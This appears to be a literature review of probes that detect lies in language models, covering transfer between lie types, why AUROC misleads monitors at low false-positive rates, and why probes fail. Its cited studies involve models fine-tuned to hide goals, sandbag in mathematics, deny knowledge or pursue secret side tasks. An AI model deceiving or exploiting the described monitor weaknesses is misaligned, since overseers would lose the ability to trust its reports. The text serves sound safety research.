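Some deception probes rank lies of a kind they weren't trained on as less deceptive than honest answers. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on fabricated statements and tested them on a model that falsely denied having hazardous knowledge. For Mistral-Small-24B, most of these probes had AUROCs of 0.12 to 0.16, where chance is 0.5, while probes trained on the false-denial dataset reached about 0.94. Training on a mix of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations did not help.

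There is also evidence for a shared component. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compares the directions for lies a model tells unprompted with those for lies it tells on instruction. It reports cosine similarities of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with 0.011 expected by chance. These correspond to angles of about 59 and 64 degrees, so the directions overlap but are far from identical. *Rift* (2026) found that deception probes transferred between small models from different families and between languages. All the lies in the study were instructed, and the largest model had 3.8 billion parameters.

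Hollinsworth and colleagues report the broadest transfer. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts from 28 kinds of source, in which almost all the lies can be identified from the transcript itself. They tested the probes on eight models fine-tuned to hide a goal, where the same denial can be true for one model and false for another. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight. However, the probe in this test was a small transformer that read several layers and tokens, so it could have succeeded without relying on a single direction. Comparing the model's next-token probabilities for admitting and denying a lie worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

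*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) offers the most convincing way to reconcile these results. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on one type of truth, such as definitions or facts about fiction, worked well on most others, but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the types together worked well on all of them. After the researchers removed the shared directions, they still found others that worked for only one type. Shared and specific directions therefore coexist, and poor transfer between two datasets does not prove that the datasets share no direction.

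The covariance spectrum helps explain which probes transfer. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data has an effective dimension below 100, in a space of 8,192 coordinates. They compare two probe directions $a$ and $b$ with a cosine weighted by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(a,b) = \frac{a^\top\Sigma b}{\sqrt{a^\top\Sigma a}\,\sqrt{b^\top\Sigma b}}$$

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. Suppose two independent coordinates have variances of 100 and 0.01, and the probes are (1, 10) and (1, −10). Their ordinary cosine is −0.98, so they seem nearly opposite. Their weighted cosine is 99/101, or 0.98, because the first coordinate accounts for almost all the variation in both scores.

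The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer across all pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Calculating the weighted cosine requires a probe trained on the target dataset, so it is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it.

Fine-tuning can change this geometry. Probes trained on other types of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the pretrained Llama-3.3-70B but 0.62 in the chat version. A probe that works before fine-tuning may therefore need retesting afterwards.

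### Why AUROC can mislead a monitor

AUROC summarises a probe's performance across all thresholds, but a monitor has to use a single threshold that rarely flags honest behaviour. Suppose that 2% of honest responses score above every lie and the other 98% score below every lie. The AUROC is 0.98, but a threshold that flags only 1% of honest responses catches no lies.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang and colleagues fed transcripts from Gemini agents through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and trained probes on its hidden states. They set each threshold by the share of neutral turns it flagged.

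| Probe | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 2% | Caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims only | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| False claims, concealment and evasion | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The 56.8% in the first row is 21 of only 37 deceptive trajectories (complete runs of an agent), so it could easily be off by 15 percentage points. The false-positive rates are per turn, and the benchmark's trajectories averaged 16 turns, so the share of honest trajectories with at least one false alarm could be higher.

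When deception is rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct ones. If one trajectory in 1,000 were deceptive and the 2% false-alarm rate applied to whole trajectories, 100,000 trajectories would produce about 57 correct alarms and 2,000 false ones.

A monitor can also have a large practical advantage even when the difference in AUROC is small. In a test where agents secretly pursued a side task, Hollinsworth and colleagues report a best AUROC of 0.987 for probes and 0.977 for monitors that read only the agent's actions. But at a 1% false-positive rate, their best probe for one large Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the relevant steps than a monitor using Kimi K3. They set these thresholds on the test data, so a deployed monitor might do worse.

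Setting a probe's threshold is a separate problem from finding its direction. Cooney and colleagues re-examined an influential 2025 probe from Apollo Research, which reportedly caught 96% of role-playing lies at a 1% false-positive rate. The released code set the threshold from individual tokens instead of whole responses. Correcting this reduced the detection rate to 73.2%.

The same type of probe did much worse on models fine-tuned to lie than on models prompted to lie. Its median AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75, and its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.85 to 0.52. The scores still ranked many lies above honest answers, but the threshold was in the wrong place. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta et al., 2026) found a similar problem in detecting rule violations. A direction was still useful in new domains, but a fixed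 threshold produced false-positive rates of 77% to 94%.

Detecting many kinds of lie with few false alarms remains difficult. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, compared six detectors on four models. With thresholds set to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, every detector caught fewer than half of the lies on every model.

### Few examples and larger models

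An overseer may have thousands of ordinary conversations and only a few confirmed lies. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the additional ordinary examples help. They trained spam probes with 1,750 negative examples and dishonesty probes with 340, and compared them with probes trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

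With one to ten positive examples, the extra negatives raised the average AUROC by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. The share of positives caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 9.3 percentage points for spam and 3.4 for dishonesty. These averages cover only the five best probes, so they may overstate the benefit. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the AUROC hardly changed. The extra negatives probably help because they give a better estimate of ordinary variation, which the probe-weight formula uses to reduce the weight on irrelevant directions.

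Artificial examples helped in moderation. For spam, doubling the number of positive examples with a language model worked about as well as doubling it with real ones, but multiplying the number by 10 or 20 with artificial examples reduced performance. Spam is a much simpler concept than deception, and a few known lies may not represent the kinds an overseer has not yet seen.

Lie detectors generally work better on more capable models. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors, two of which were probes, on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The rank correlation between a model's general capability and a detector's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 across the four detectors. The models were prompted to lie, so the trend may not apply to lies that arise from training. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that probes on larger Qwen3 models often needed fewer positive examples,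 but only for spam, and the trend was uneven.

### Three reasons a probe can fail

The signal may be absent because the model does not hold the belief that would make its statement a lie. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models fine-tuned to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them believed what they denied. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a model that secretly underperforms in mathematics. Their probe detected its denials with an AUROC of only 0.63, but this rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behaviour. The model may not have represented its hidden goal until it came up in the conversation. A failed probe doesn't prove that the signal is absent, because another probe or another token might reveal it. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, for example, unprompted lies left almost no linear signal at the last token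 of the prompt, but probes could detect them from the response.

The signal may instead be present but weak, either because it lies in low-variance directions or because stronger features mask it. Low variance is unlikely to be the main problem for Yoo and Skapars, since the 100 highest-variance directions were enough to reach AUROCs of 0.869 to 0.950. Signal in the lower-variance directions might still explain some of the remaining errors.

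Al Zami and colleagues provide better evidence that one feature can hide another. They compared questions that a model could answer with questions that nobody could answer, and inserted the same denial after each, so that it was a lie in the first case and honest in the second. The resulting direction separated the lies from the honest denials in two of four models, and narrowly in a third. Directions derived from honest and deceptive role-play mostly tracked the wording of the reply. When the wording was held fixed, they usually separated honest from deceptive replies no better than random directions did.

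The evidence that probes use the wrong direction is stronger. Yoo and Skapars recovered most of the lost performance on two targets by changing only which directions a probe could use. Natarajan and colleagues found that probes trained on the target reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of their ten datasets. But a probe trained on the target can score well without detecting deception. In the dataset on hazardous knowledge, 125 of Llama's 139 lies were denials of knowledge, and checking only whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916. A high score within that dataset is therefore weak evidence that the probe detects deception.

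More varied training data can make a poor choice of direction less likely. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that detection of hidden side tasks was still improving at about 153,000 training examples. Moustafa and colleagues saw no benefit from mixing lie types, but they used only 1,000 examples from a single collection. The data probably need to vary in setting and wording as well as type of lie, so that no superficial cue predicts the label everywhere.
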